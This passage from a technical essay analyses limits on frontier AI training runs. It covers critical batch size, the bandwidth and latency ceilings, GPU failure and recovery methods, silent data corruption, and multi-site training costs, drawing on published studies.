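Here b_noise is the noise scale, the batch size at which the random error is as large as the gradient. With the example's noise scale of a million tokens, a step with 10,000 tokens achieves 1% of the greatest possible improvement, a step with a million achieves 50%, and a step with 100 million achieves 99%. The first hundredfold increase in batch size makes each step fifty times as useful, but the second slightly less than doubles the improvement.

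In this theory, the noise scale is the critical batch size. Researchers measure it by training with different batch sizes until the models reach the same loss, the average error in their predictions. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that their results fit

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + b/b_crit).

| Batch, relative to the critical size | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum | Steps needed, relative to the minimum |
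|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 but takes 1.8 times as much arithmetic, a trade that a developer in a hurry may well accept. Moving from the second to the third cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.8 and takes 5.5 times as much arithmetic.

The critical batch size isn't a sharp threshold, and researchers define it in different ways. Some put it where training needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, which on this curve is one-fifth of the batch size given by Bergsma and colleagues' definition. Others look for a bend in a graph of steps against batch size, but *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) warns that a graph can have several bends, none of which marks the critical size. Published values can therefore differ severalfold without contradicting one another.

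The critical batch size also rises as a model improves. A poor model makes errors large enough to show up in a small sample. As the model gets closer to the true pattern of the text, its errors shrink, and it takes more tokens to tell which way to adjust it. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured this rise within single runs and argues that the best fixed batch size is roughly the average of the critical size over the run. Developers can do better by starting with small batches and enlarging them during training.

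### The bandwidth limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these ideas to calculate how large a three-month training run could be. Their model is theoretical, and they ran no experiments on large clusters. A program tries the possible ways to divide a simplified network among GPUs and searches for the smallest cluster that finishes in time. The simulated GPUs never fail and the experts always receive equal shares of the tokens, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

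The first limit comes from bandwidth. A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of computing power. A model with ten times as many parameters then needs ten times as many tokens, so training it takes a hundred times as much arithmetic, and a hundred times as many GPUs to finish in the same three months. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic. Each GPU therefore does a tenth as much arithmetic per step and spends more of its time waiting for data.

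For dense models, in which every token uses every parameter, utilisation on H100 servers drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit is slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia raised the H100's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its memory and connections. Developers can go past these limits, because adding GPUs still makes the machine faster, but each added GPU contributes less.

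Builders are planning data centres that come close to this limit. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's first 4.25 GW in Ohio could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months with GB200 racks. These racks should raise the limit, because NVLink joins 72 GPUs in each rack, compared with eight in an H100 server. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s that were all connected to each other at NVLink speed, utilisation stayed high until 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The limit for GB200 machines is probably between that figure and the original limit, which would give the Ohio site enough bandwidth to work as one machine.

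### The latency limit

The second limit comes from delay, and no number of GPUs can overcome it. A model with L blocks has a chain of 4L multiplications in each step. If each takes at least a time t, the step takes at least 4Lt. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, or 20N/b steps, so the whole run takes at least

4Lt × 20N/b = 80NLt/b.

Setting this equal to the available time T gives the largest possible model:

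N = (b/L) × T/(80t).

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and a delay of 9 microseconds. Half of the delay is the shortest time they measured for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and the other half allows for the network. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so

N = (4 × 10⁶ ÷ 100) × 7.8 × 10⁶ ÷ (80 × 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁴.

This model would have 430 trillion parameters, about forty times as many as Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. By the rule of six, training it would take 6 × N × 20N = 120N², or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would take about 2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. Each step in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run takes more than a thousand times as long, so communication delay is a very small part of that run's duration.

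With today's chips, a single campus would run out of electricity long before it reached this limit. At 30% utilisation, a three-month run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would need almost 4,000 GW of IT power in GB200 racks, roughly the combined average output of the world's power stations. If chips reached the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for 8-bit arithmetic, the same run would need about 11 GW. The latency limit could therefore matter to a single campus one day, but not to any site now under construction.

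If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, they will reach the H100 bandwidth limit in about 2028 and the latency limit in about 2032. Both dates depend on the assumed batch size, which is the weakest part of the calculation.

### How large can the batch be?

The largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size, because a larger batch allows a proportionally larger model, which also needs more tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of 63 million tokens, almost sixteen times the assumed 4 million. With that batch and L still fixed at 100, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁵ parameters and a limit of about 6 × 10³³ FLOP, 250 times higher than before.

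The increase is smaller on a fairer comparison. In their full simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph scale the batch size with the sixth root of training compute and the square root of the model's sparsity. For a model as sparse as DeepSeek v3, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this rule gives a batch of 26 million tokens. DeepSeek used 63 million, about 2.4 times as many, which would raise the limit roughly sixfold. DeepSeek may also have accepted some wasted tokens to finish sooner, so its choice doesn't prove that the batch was below the critical size.

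Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, trained hundreds of models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens were required to reach a given loss. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and didn't depend on model size. Zhang and colleagues had found almost the same rate of growth in 2024 with a different training method, which makes the result more believable.

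Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that utilisation in the simulation starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, instead of 2 × 10²⁸, when the critical batch size follows Zhang and colleagues' formula, 17.75 × (tokens)^0.47. For the 640 trillion tokens that a 1 GW site could process in 100 days with a suitable model, the formula gives a critical batch of 160 million tokens. The run would then take about 4 million steps of two seconds each, far above the 3.6-millisecond minimum. But Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to a model with only 302 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation.

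A small experiment suggests that the formula doesn't overestimate the critical batch size, at least for short runs. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The loss varied by no more than 0.004, so all the batches were below the critical size. The formula gives only 0.9 million tokens for that amount of data, although its criterion for the critical size isn't quite the same as the paper's.

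Researchers disagree more about the best batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted an existing set of runs and found that the best batch size grows with the number of tokens to the power 0.57. Other published exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69. With a thousand times as many tokens, the best batch would be 14 times larger at the lowest exponent and 116 times larger at the highest. If the critical batch size grew at these rates, the latency limit would rise between 200-fold and 13,000-fold.

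Schaipp's formula for the loss also has a separate term for the number of steps. A larger batch does not change that term, so according to the formula, a developer can never fully make up for fewer steps by training on more tokens.

### Better optimisers

The largest useful batch size depends partly on the optimiser. Most of these measurements used AdamW, the standard optimiser, which scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and keeps a few strong directions from dominating the update. In tests on a 320-million-parameter model, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's critical batch was at least as large as AdamW's.

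The largest published tests come from Nvidia. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. When trained with Muon in batches of 75 million tokens, the model did about as well on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics as when trained with AdamW in batches of 25 million. Tripling the batch size would cut the number of steps needed for a similar model to a third, although the Muon run started with batches of 2 million tokens and built up to the full size.

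Results for a 72-billion-parameter model were more mixed. With Muon and twice the batch size, it had a higher average coding score than with AdamW (63.5 compared with 59.0) but a lower mathematics score (80.8 compared with 84.0). Khona and colleagues also tried batches of 100 million tokens on another 30-billion-parameter model. Muon stayed stable, as did SOAP, an optimiser that needs much more memory, although SOAP had become unstable at large batch sizes until they changed how it updates its statistics.

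These results make the assumed batch size of 4 million tokens look outdated. But the larger experiments used only about 5 × 10²² FLOP, 26,000 times less than Nesov's estimate for the largest current models. Batches of 100 million tokens seem realistic for frontier runs, but batches of several billion are still speculative.

### Sparse models

Sparse models can probably use larger batches because each expert sees only part of the batch. In an example from Khona and colleagues, a model sends each token to eight of its 256 experts, so a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert only about 3 million. The parts of the model that every token passes through still receive all 100 million, so the batch becomes too large for them first.

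Sparsity can also lower the limit set by latency. If each token uses one eighteenth of the parameters, as in DeepSeek v3, the largest run contains one eighteenth as much arithmetic for the same number of parameters and steps. In the 63-million-token case, this lowers the limit from 6 × 10³³ to 3 × 10³² FLOP. Sparsity raises the limit only if it lets the batch grow faster than the square root of the sparsity. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the batch grows exactly that fast, which makes the two effects cancel, but they knew of no measurement that could confirm or refute this. They were also unsure whether 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio for sparse models.

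### Fewer layers, shorter delays and longer runs

The other quantities in the formula are harder to change in a real system than in a calculation. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others at their original values.

| Change | Largest model | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 50 blocks instead of 100 | 2 times larger | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Delay of 0.9 microseconds instead of 9 | 10 times larger | 2 × 10³³ FLOP |
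| Six months instead of three | 2 times larger | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 25 times smaller | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

A wider, shallower model does more of its work in parallel, but developers have usually made larger models deeper as well as wider. In the models that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph examined, the number of layers grew with roughly the 0.27th power of the number of parameters. At 430 trillion parameters, this trend would give nearly 800 layers rather than 100. The calculation still holds because the batch should grow at about the same rate as the number of layers, and the result depends only on the ratio b/L.

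If developers could keep the number of layers constant, the limit would rise by several orders of magnitude. Nvidia's models with 30 and 72 billion parameters both have 52 layers, so some growth without extra depth is possible. There is little research on what a very large model would lose by being shallow, so that loss is much less certain. The formula also assumes that attention runs alongside the other multiplications in each block. If attention has to come first, as in many models, the chain of steps is longer. Doubling the chain's length would cut the largest run to a quarter.

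A delay of 0.9 microseconds would be only a few times longer than a GPU takes to fetch data from its own memory, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could do better. Epoch AI notes that delay has improved less than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017. Shorter delays alone would do little for utilisation. H100 utilisation started to fall at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the simulation, and cutting all delays tenfold raised that point to 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Combining the same cut with NVLink-speed connections between all the GPUs raised it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

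Longer runs need no new technology, but Epoch AI says that they rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and software become outdated.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of training smaller models on more text, which developers do because small models are cheaper to serve. The chain of operations limits the number of steps, and therefore the number of tokens. At 500 tokens per parameter, a developer reaches that token limit with a much smaller model. The penalty should be less than 25-fold in practice, because training on more tokens also raises the critical batch size. A developer could avoid the limit by training a huge model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but would get a worse model for the same computing power.

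### How much of the delay is the speed of light

A signal needs 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre because light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Inside a rack, where the cables are about 2 metres long, this delay is about 0.01 microseconds. Most of the 9 microseconds comes from starting programs on the GPU, reading memory and handling messages. The values below come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

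| Source of delay | Microseconds | Fibre with the same delay |
|---|---|---|
| One message over InfiniBand, a fast network | about 1 | 200 m |
| Shortest matrix multiplication on an A100 | 4.5 | 900 m |
| All-reduce among eight GPUs in one server | about 10 | 2 km |

Eight GPUs in the same box take as long to add up their results as light takes to cross a large campus. The physical minimum for this delay is much lower than what today's hardware achieves, if the GPUs stay close together.

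Distance matters most for tensor parallelism, which developers keep within a rack. If the GPUs involved were a kilometre apart, the communication delay would rise from 9 to 14 microseconds, which would cut the size of the largest possible training run by almost 60%.

The gradient exchange between replicas tolerates distance much better, though how much depends on the method. If the replicas pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, 512 replicas need 1,022 messages one after another. In a tree, they combine their results in pairs, then in fours and so on, which takes only 18 stages. If every message crossed 2 kilometres of fibre and spent another microsecond in the network, the ring would add 11 milliseconds to the step and the tree 0.2. Both delays are negligible in a step that lasts seconds. Near the latency limit, however, the ring would take three times as long as the rest of the step.

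### A test for the ceiling

A developer could test how close a machine is to these limits by doubling the number of GPUs while keeping the model and batch size the same. If the machine has plenty of bandwidth and the delays are small, each step would take half as long. If bandwidth is the limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis implies that the machine would run only about 1.6 to 1.7 times faster. If delay is the limit, the step time wouldn't change.

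The developer would also have to test whether a larger batch could still help. It could train three copies from a checkpoint late in a large run, using the usual batch size, twice that size and four times that size, and adjusting the size of the updates for each. If all three reach the same loss after the same number of tokens, the run is still below its critical batch size, and the developer can use more GPUs by enlarging the batch. The extra copies need to run only long enough for any difference to become clear, so the test might use a few per cent of the full run's compute.

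The ceiling is near only if, for a frontier model trained with a good optimiser, adding GPUs no longer makes each step faster and larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps. No developer has published results showing both at that scale. A developer that found both would do better to use additional GPUs for separate experiments or for serving users than to make the same run larger.

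## Failures and lost training time

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation leaves out GPU failures. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100 fails on average once every 50,000 hours, or almost six years. With 100,000 GPUs, that means a failure every half hour, and in ordinary synchronous training each failure stops every GPU.

### Why one fault stops the run

When a GPU breaks, its replica loses part of the model or the calculation and can't finish the step. The other replicas then wait for its gradient. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a delay spreads when GPUs pass pieces of data around a ring. A GPU that sends its data late delays its neighbour, which delays the next, and within a few hundred milliseconds the whole cluster is waiting.

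By then all the GPUs look equally stuck, which makes the faulty one hard to find. In one case at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, every GPU hung without an error message and the job timed out after ten minutes. Engineers reproduced the fault only by running a small training job for more than six hours.

The usual remedy is to replace the faulty server and restart training from the last checkpoint. Every GPU has to restart, because standard communication software needs the full list of GPUs at the start and can't simply drop one later.

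### What a failure costs

If each GPU fails once in m hours on average, a machine with N GPUs has a failure every T = m/N hours. If recovery takes R hours,

useful share of time = 1 − R/T = 1 − RN/m.

With Epoch AI's failure rate and a ten-minute recovery, 16,384 GPUs lose about 5% of their time, 100,000 lose a third, and 300,000 lose all of it. The last figure is too high because T in this formula is the time from one failure to the next, which includes the recovery. If GPUs fail only while they are training, T should count only training time. The useful share is then T/(T + R), which is 50% at 300,000 GPUs. The two formulas give nearly the same result when failures are rare.

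The machine also has to repeat the steps since the last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce this repeated work, but saving them takes time too. Suppose that the machine spends c seconds saving a checkpoint every t seconds. Saving then costs c/t of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and wastes t/2 seconds, which costs t/(2T). The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, at

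t = √(2cT).

Epoch AI estimates that saving the training state of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 2.5 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves is about four minutes, and the machine loses 2.1% of training time. With 100,000 GPUs and the same saving time, the machine should save every 95 seconds and would lose about 5%.

Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs. Saving a checkpoint would take as long as the time between failures only at around 70 million GPUs, or 560 million if GPUs copied their data into one another's memory instead of to storage. But these figures leave out the time to restart the machine, which becomes a problem at a much smaller scale. If a restart takes ten minutes, recovery takes as long as the time between failures at 300,000 GPUs.

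### How often large runs stop

Epoch AI's failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Later records give different rates. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that had 155 incidents, not counting restarts for planned changes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues describe the largest case, a run on 32,000 GPUs.

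| Record | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | about 14 hours | 130,000 |
| Lablup | 504 | 78 hours | 39,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, if servers hold eight GPUs | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, figure for a larger machine | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

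The companies don't count quite the same things. Lablup's 17 failures, for example, include servers that had merely become slow.

Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs lost only 3 to 5% of its time. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. High-bandwidth memory was the largest source, at 23%, followed by devices on the PCIe connections inside the server, at 18%. Faulty arithmetic in the GPU used to be the main cause, but Meta cut it to 7% by fixing particular faults and removing GPUs that malfunctioned. At Lablup, the most common failures were in the NVLink connections between GPUs, but there were only 17 events, so the order could easily be due to chance.

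Salpekar and colleagues expect much more lost training time with 100,000 GPUs. They expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery each time, which leaves 8 minutes out of 18, or 44%, for training.

The 18-minute figure doesn't follow from the paper's failure rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The paper doesn't state how many GPUs each server holds, but H100 servers normally hold eight. At eight per server, a machine with 100,000 GPUs would have 12,500 servers and 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. To get 18 minutes, each server would have to hold only about three GPUs, or the failure rate would have to be almost three times higher. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the figure to their own studies in one place and to production data in another, and don't show how they got it. The larger cluster may have had a higher failure rate per server.

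The losses in the smaller run fit the lower failure rate better. With an interruption every 2.6 hours, a loss of 3 to 5% is 5 to 8 minutes per interruption, which is a plausible restart time. At the higher rate, the run would have stopped every 56 minutes and recovered in two or three minutes. That seems too fast, since the first step after a restart can alone take several minutes.

If failures come every 50 minutes, a ten-minute recovery leaves 80% of the time for training, which is poor but much better than 44%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because Meta's ten minutes don't include the time spent repeating steps since the last checkpoint.

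Recovery also gets slower as the machine grows. Meta needed 17 seconds to reconnect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000, so six times as many GPUs took twelve times as long. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates that a machine with 600,000 GPUs would have a failure every five minutes, with restarts that may take more than an hour. Such a machine would spend less than a tenth of its time training.

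### Restarting faster

ByteDance kept synchronous training and made restarts faster. Its system keeps spare servers ready with their software loaded. A job on 1,024 servers needs only four spares to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time. When it isn't clear which server is at fault, the system removes the whole group of suspects so that training can continue while engineers investigate. It also saves a checkpoint at every step in the memory of other servers, which slows training by less than 0.9%.

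The 9,600-GPU job reached up to 97% useful time with this system. It had an incident every 14 hours, so a 3% loss is about 25 minutes per incident. On 100,000 GPUs, incidents would happen ten times as often, and the same delay would take up nearly a third of the time.

Smaller operators can have much longer stops. Lablup studied twelve cases in which software repeatedly restarted a failed job. Four of the twelve succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries. The typical downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without. More than half of the times that operators excluded a server from a job, it was one of the same three servers out of 63, so removing a few bad machines may help more than improving the restart process.

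Not every failure requires new hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the training state outside the running program, so the state survives a crash and the same GPUs can resume. The paper reports more than 95% useful time in a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, but its real tests used at most 72.

### Training on without the broken replica

Salpekar and colleagues avoid stopping the whole machine for the full recovery from a failure. They divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 each.

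1. The other replicas wait up to 60 seconds for its gradient and then treat it as lost.
2. They agree on a new list of members and rebuild the all-reduce without replica 12. Standard software runs this exchange mainly on the GPUs, which are bad at such decisions. Meta therefore gave control to the servers' ordinary processors and left only the data transfer to the GPUs.
3. Replicas that hadn't finished the exchange repeat the step. Training then continues with eleven replicas and a batch one twelfth smaller.
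4. Meanwhile, replica 12 gets a new server and restarts its own 8,192 GPUs.
5. At the start of step 100, say, replica 12 is ready to return. While the others compute that step, it copies the state they had at the end of step 99 from their memory.
6. At the end of step 100, replica 12 contributes a gradient of zeros. All twelve replicas receive the same total, make the same update and begin step 101 together.

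The zeros work because an update depends only on the previous state and the total gradient. If the gradients of the eleven working replicas add up to 33 for some parameter, adding replica 12's zero leaves the total at 33. Replica 12 also receives that total, so it doesn't have to repeat the steps it missed.

With smaller replicas, each failure would take out fewer GPUs. But every replica needs a full copy of the training state, which takes up memory, so Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

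Meta tested this on the 98,000 GPUs by deliberately stopping one replica. The other eleven stalled for about three minutes, and again for about 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. Software that prevents sudden drops in power use caused 45 seconds of the first stall, and a bug caused another 45. Meta has since found fixes for both but hadn't repeated the test, so the total of three minutes in its calculation is partly a projection. In each 18-minute cycle, all twelve replicas would train for 8 minutes and eleven for another 7:

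(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%.

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) With the stalls Meta measured, the result is 72%. If failures come every 50 minutes instead, the result with the projected stall is 93%.

The effect on model quality is less certain, because Meta could run the full machine only briefly. It studied quality on 256 GPUs, with models of 3 billion active parameters. Even when engineers removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, the models ended up about as good as those trained without failures. Their progress fluctuated more, but Meta reduced the fluctuations by making smaller updates while replicas were missing. The theory of batch sizes also suggests little harm, since a batch one twelfth smaller makes the random error in the gradient only about 4% larger.

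Google had already used a similar method in a full training run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that continues with fewer groups of chips after a local failure. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and the machine ran at about 97% of full speed while the missing group recovered. Over the whole run, it spent 93.4% of the time computing. Google has published few details of the method, but its result is stronger evidence than Meta's single test.

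### Slow chips

A GPU that still works but has become slow, known as a straggler, can waste more training time than a broken one. If one GPU in 100,000 runs at 90% of its normal speed, every other GPU waits for it, and the whole machine slows to 90%, as if 10,000 GPUs were missing. Meta's remedy doesn't help here, because the healthy replicas still wait for the slow one at every step.

Slow GPUs often produce no error code. Lablup cites a study of large clusters in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had a straggler, and these jobs took 35% longer on average. Another study it cites found that stragglers wasted 10.4% of GPU time, mostly because the software had divided the work unevenly, which replacing hardware wouldn't fix.

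Deng and colleagues built a tool that records how far each GPU has got with its communication. At ByteDance, it detected problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identified the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60%.

### Wrong results without an error

Sometimes a GPU calculates a wrong number and the hardware reports no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The all-reduce adds the wrong number to the total and sends the result to every copy of the model, so they all have the same error and comparing them afterwards doesn't reveal it.

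The damage can also be hard to recognise because loss varies from step to step anyway. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) points out that a single error is easily missed among millions of operations. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that the largest immediate errors aren't always the most harmful, because some fade as training continues while others bias later updates.

In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Ordinary hardware tests miss many such faults; at ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool found only 70% of them.

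ByteDance finds the remaining faulty servers by rerunning part of the job on separate groups of servers and seeing which group shows the fault. Engineers then repeat the test with new groups, chosen so that no two servers are together both times. They remove the one server that was in the faulty group in both tests.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. If Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each, its 37 interruptions amount to about one per 1.5 million. At these rates, a machine with 100,000 GPUs would have an incident every 15 to 20 hours. In its 2023 *Gemini* report, Google expected one every week or two. Computer Architecture Today calls measuring the true rate "a contradiction in terms", but it must be higher than these figures, which include only the errors that someone noticed.

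Checking for errors during training seems to slow it by an acceptable amount. The detection system in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* slowed training by 0.86%. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues run every operation twice, partly by reusing calculations that training already repeats to save memory, and this slowed training by 3 to 14% on up to 32 GPUs. When a check finds a suspicious update, the machine can often repeat the step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

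### Whether failures limit the size of the machine

At Epoch AI's failure rate, one of the roughly 2.1 million GPUs in the first stage of the Ohio site would fail every 86 seconds. To spend 90% of its time training, a single run on the whole site could stall for only about nine seconds per failure. That limit would be 22 seconds at the lowest failure rate in the table above and five seconds at the highest. Meta's three-minute stall would be far too long, and so would the tens of seconds that Google lost.

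This delay comes from engineering choices, not physical limits. A third of Meta's three minutes is a timeout that its engineers chose, and better monitoring could shorten it. Repeating the interrupted step took about another 20 seconds, but the healthy replicas could skip the repeat by using the gradients they already have, which would make the batch smaller for that step. Lee and colleagues propose a stricter method, in which other replicas recompute the missing gradients so that the update stays exactly the same. In their simulations, this took two to three times as much computing, which is a large increase to avoid a slightly smaller batch. Replicas that synchronise less often can tolerate still more failures, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports 88% useful time in a simulation of 1.2 million chips.

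Failures probably don't limit the size of a training run, but somewhere beyond 100,000 GPUs they make it impractical to require every GPU to be healthy before any can continue. The healthy replicas can still finish each step together.

Spare hardware adds relatively little expense. Epoch AI calculates that a machine with a million GPUs would need about 480 spare servers, less than 0.4% of the total, if each repair took a day. Developers still need checkpoints in separate storage, because a fire or power cut can destroy every copy of the training state in the machine's memory at once.

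## Training one model across distant sites

A developer that can't get enough electricity at one site can put some of a model's replicas at one or more other sites. The sites then have to exchange gradients over hundreds or thousands of kilometres of fibre. Whether this works depends mostly on how often they exchange gradients and how much data they send.

### One exchange per step

Data parallelism suits long distances because the replicas exchange gradients only once per step. Tensor parallelism would be too slow over the same links. Each step of the hypothetical run on 102,400 GPUs has a chain of 400 matrix multiplications. If a developer split each multiplication between two sites 1,000 km apart, each would wait at least 5 milliseconds for a signal, which would add at least 2 seconds to a step with 0.8 seconds of arithmetic.

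The sites can also do most of the adding before they send anything. Nvidia uses a three-round version of the all-reduce for this:

1. The GPUs at each site add up their gradients, until each GPU holds the site's total for one piece.
2. Each GPU exchanges its piece with a partner at the other site, and both add the two together.
3. The GPUs at each site share the finished pieces among themselves.

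With two sites, only one gradient's worth of data crosses the long link in each direction, whether a site has a thousand GPUs or a million.

Pipeline parallelism is the other candidate, since it sends only the results at the boundary between two groups of layers from one site to another. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) compared it with data parallelism at Meta, using test clusters and simulations. Data parallelism did better for dense models because it uses the long links less often. For sparse models with many experts, they recommend putting the pipeline across the long links. Replicas have to exchange gradients for every expert, so their traffic grows with the number of experts, while the traffic between pipeline stages doesn't.

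### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, a data centre sits beside each of 23 gas plants in an area that stretches from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. A 4,800 km fibre ring connects the data centres. Each one processes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power.

Partial sums travel around the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries about one full gradient each way. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each gradient value takes 16 bits:

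72 × 10¹² × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 1.15 petabits.

A link of 6 petabits per second carries this in 0.19 seconds. Travel around the ring takes another 0.024 seconds, and the switches at all 23 sites add less than a millisecond. The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds of computation per step. Even if every GPU sat idle throughout the exchange, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days.

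Six petabits per second is thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but on land about 120 pairs of fibres could carry it. Each pair can carry 64 wavelengths of light at 800 gigabits per second each. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, for a total of $410 million.

That total is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out the transceivers. Each link needs 7,500 at each end, so the ring needs 345,000. At $10,000 each (a guess, ten times the round figure used earlier for a short-range transceiver), they would cost about $3.5 billion. Patel and colleagues say the light also needs amplifying every 60 to 100 km. Epoch AI allows at most $5 million for this, which looks like the cost for one fibre pair. For 120 pairs, it would be closer to $600 million. The network would then cost about $4.5 billion,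 eleven times the published estimate. That is still under 2% of the roughly $240 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data centres and racks.

The batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is a bigger worry, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from Bergsma and colleagues' experiments on far smaller models. If the batch has to be smaller, training on the same 2,000 trillion tokens takes more steps, and every step needs another exchange of the same size.

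| Batch | Where the number comes from | Computation per step | Extra training time, with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens | Epoch AI's extrapolation | 4.8 s | 4.5% |
| 276 million | Zhang and colleagues' formula for the critical batch size | 1.2 s | 18% |
| 100 million | largest batch in Nvidia's optimiser tests | 0.43 s | 50% |
| 63 million | DeepSeek v3 | 0.27 s | 79% |

The last column is pessimistic because the exchange can overlap with the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of the computation. In the ideal case, a developer could run nearly all of the exchange during that pass in every row but the last. The real overlap would be smaller if each replica processed its tokens in many portions, because a gradient isn't complete until the last portion is done.

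Tripling the bandwidth would also help, cutting the 18% to about 7%. But the racks at the smallest site have ports for only 44 petabits per second, so two links could get at most 22 each, and that would leave nothing for traffic inside the site. Even then, the exchange would add 28% at DeepSeek's batch size.

Sparsity makes training across sites harder. The model uses only 4 trillion of its parameters for each token, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would need the same amount of arithmetic but one eighteenth of the traffic.

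### Finished runs, tests and announcements

Google has trained released models across several buildings, though probably over short distances. Patel and colleagues describe its software, MegaScaler, which divides a synchronous run among groups of chips on one campus and among campuses in the same region. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI guesses that Google used two to four buildings close together, drawing between 20 and 200 MW. *multicluster training* quotes the phrase "trained across multiple sites" about Gemini, but the phrase gives no distance and could describe two ends of one campus.

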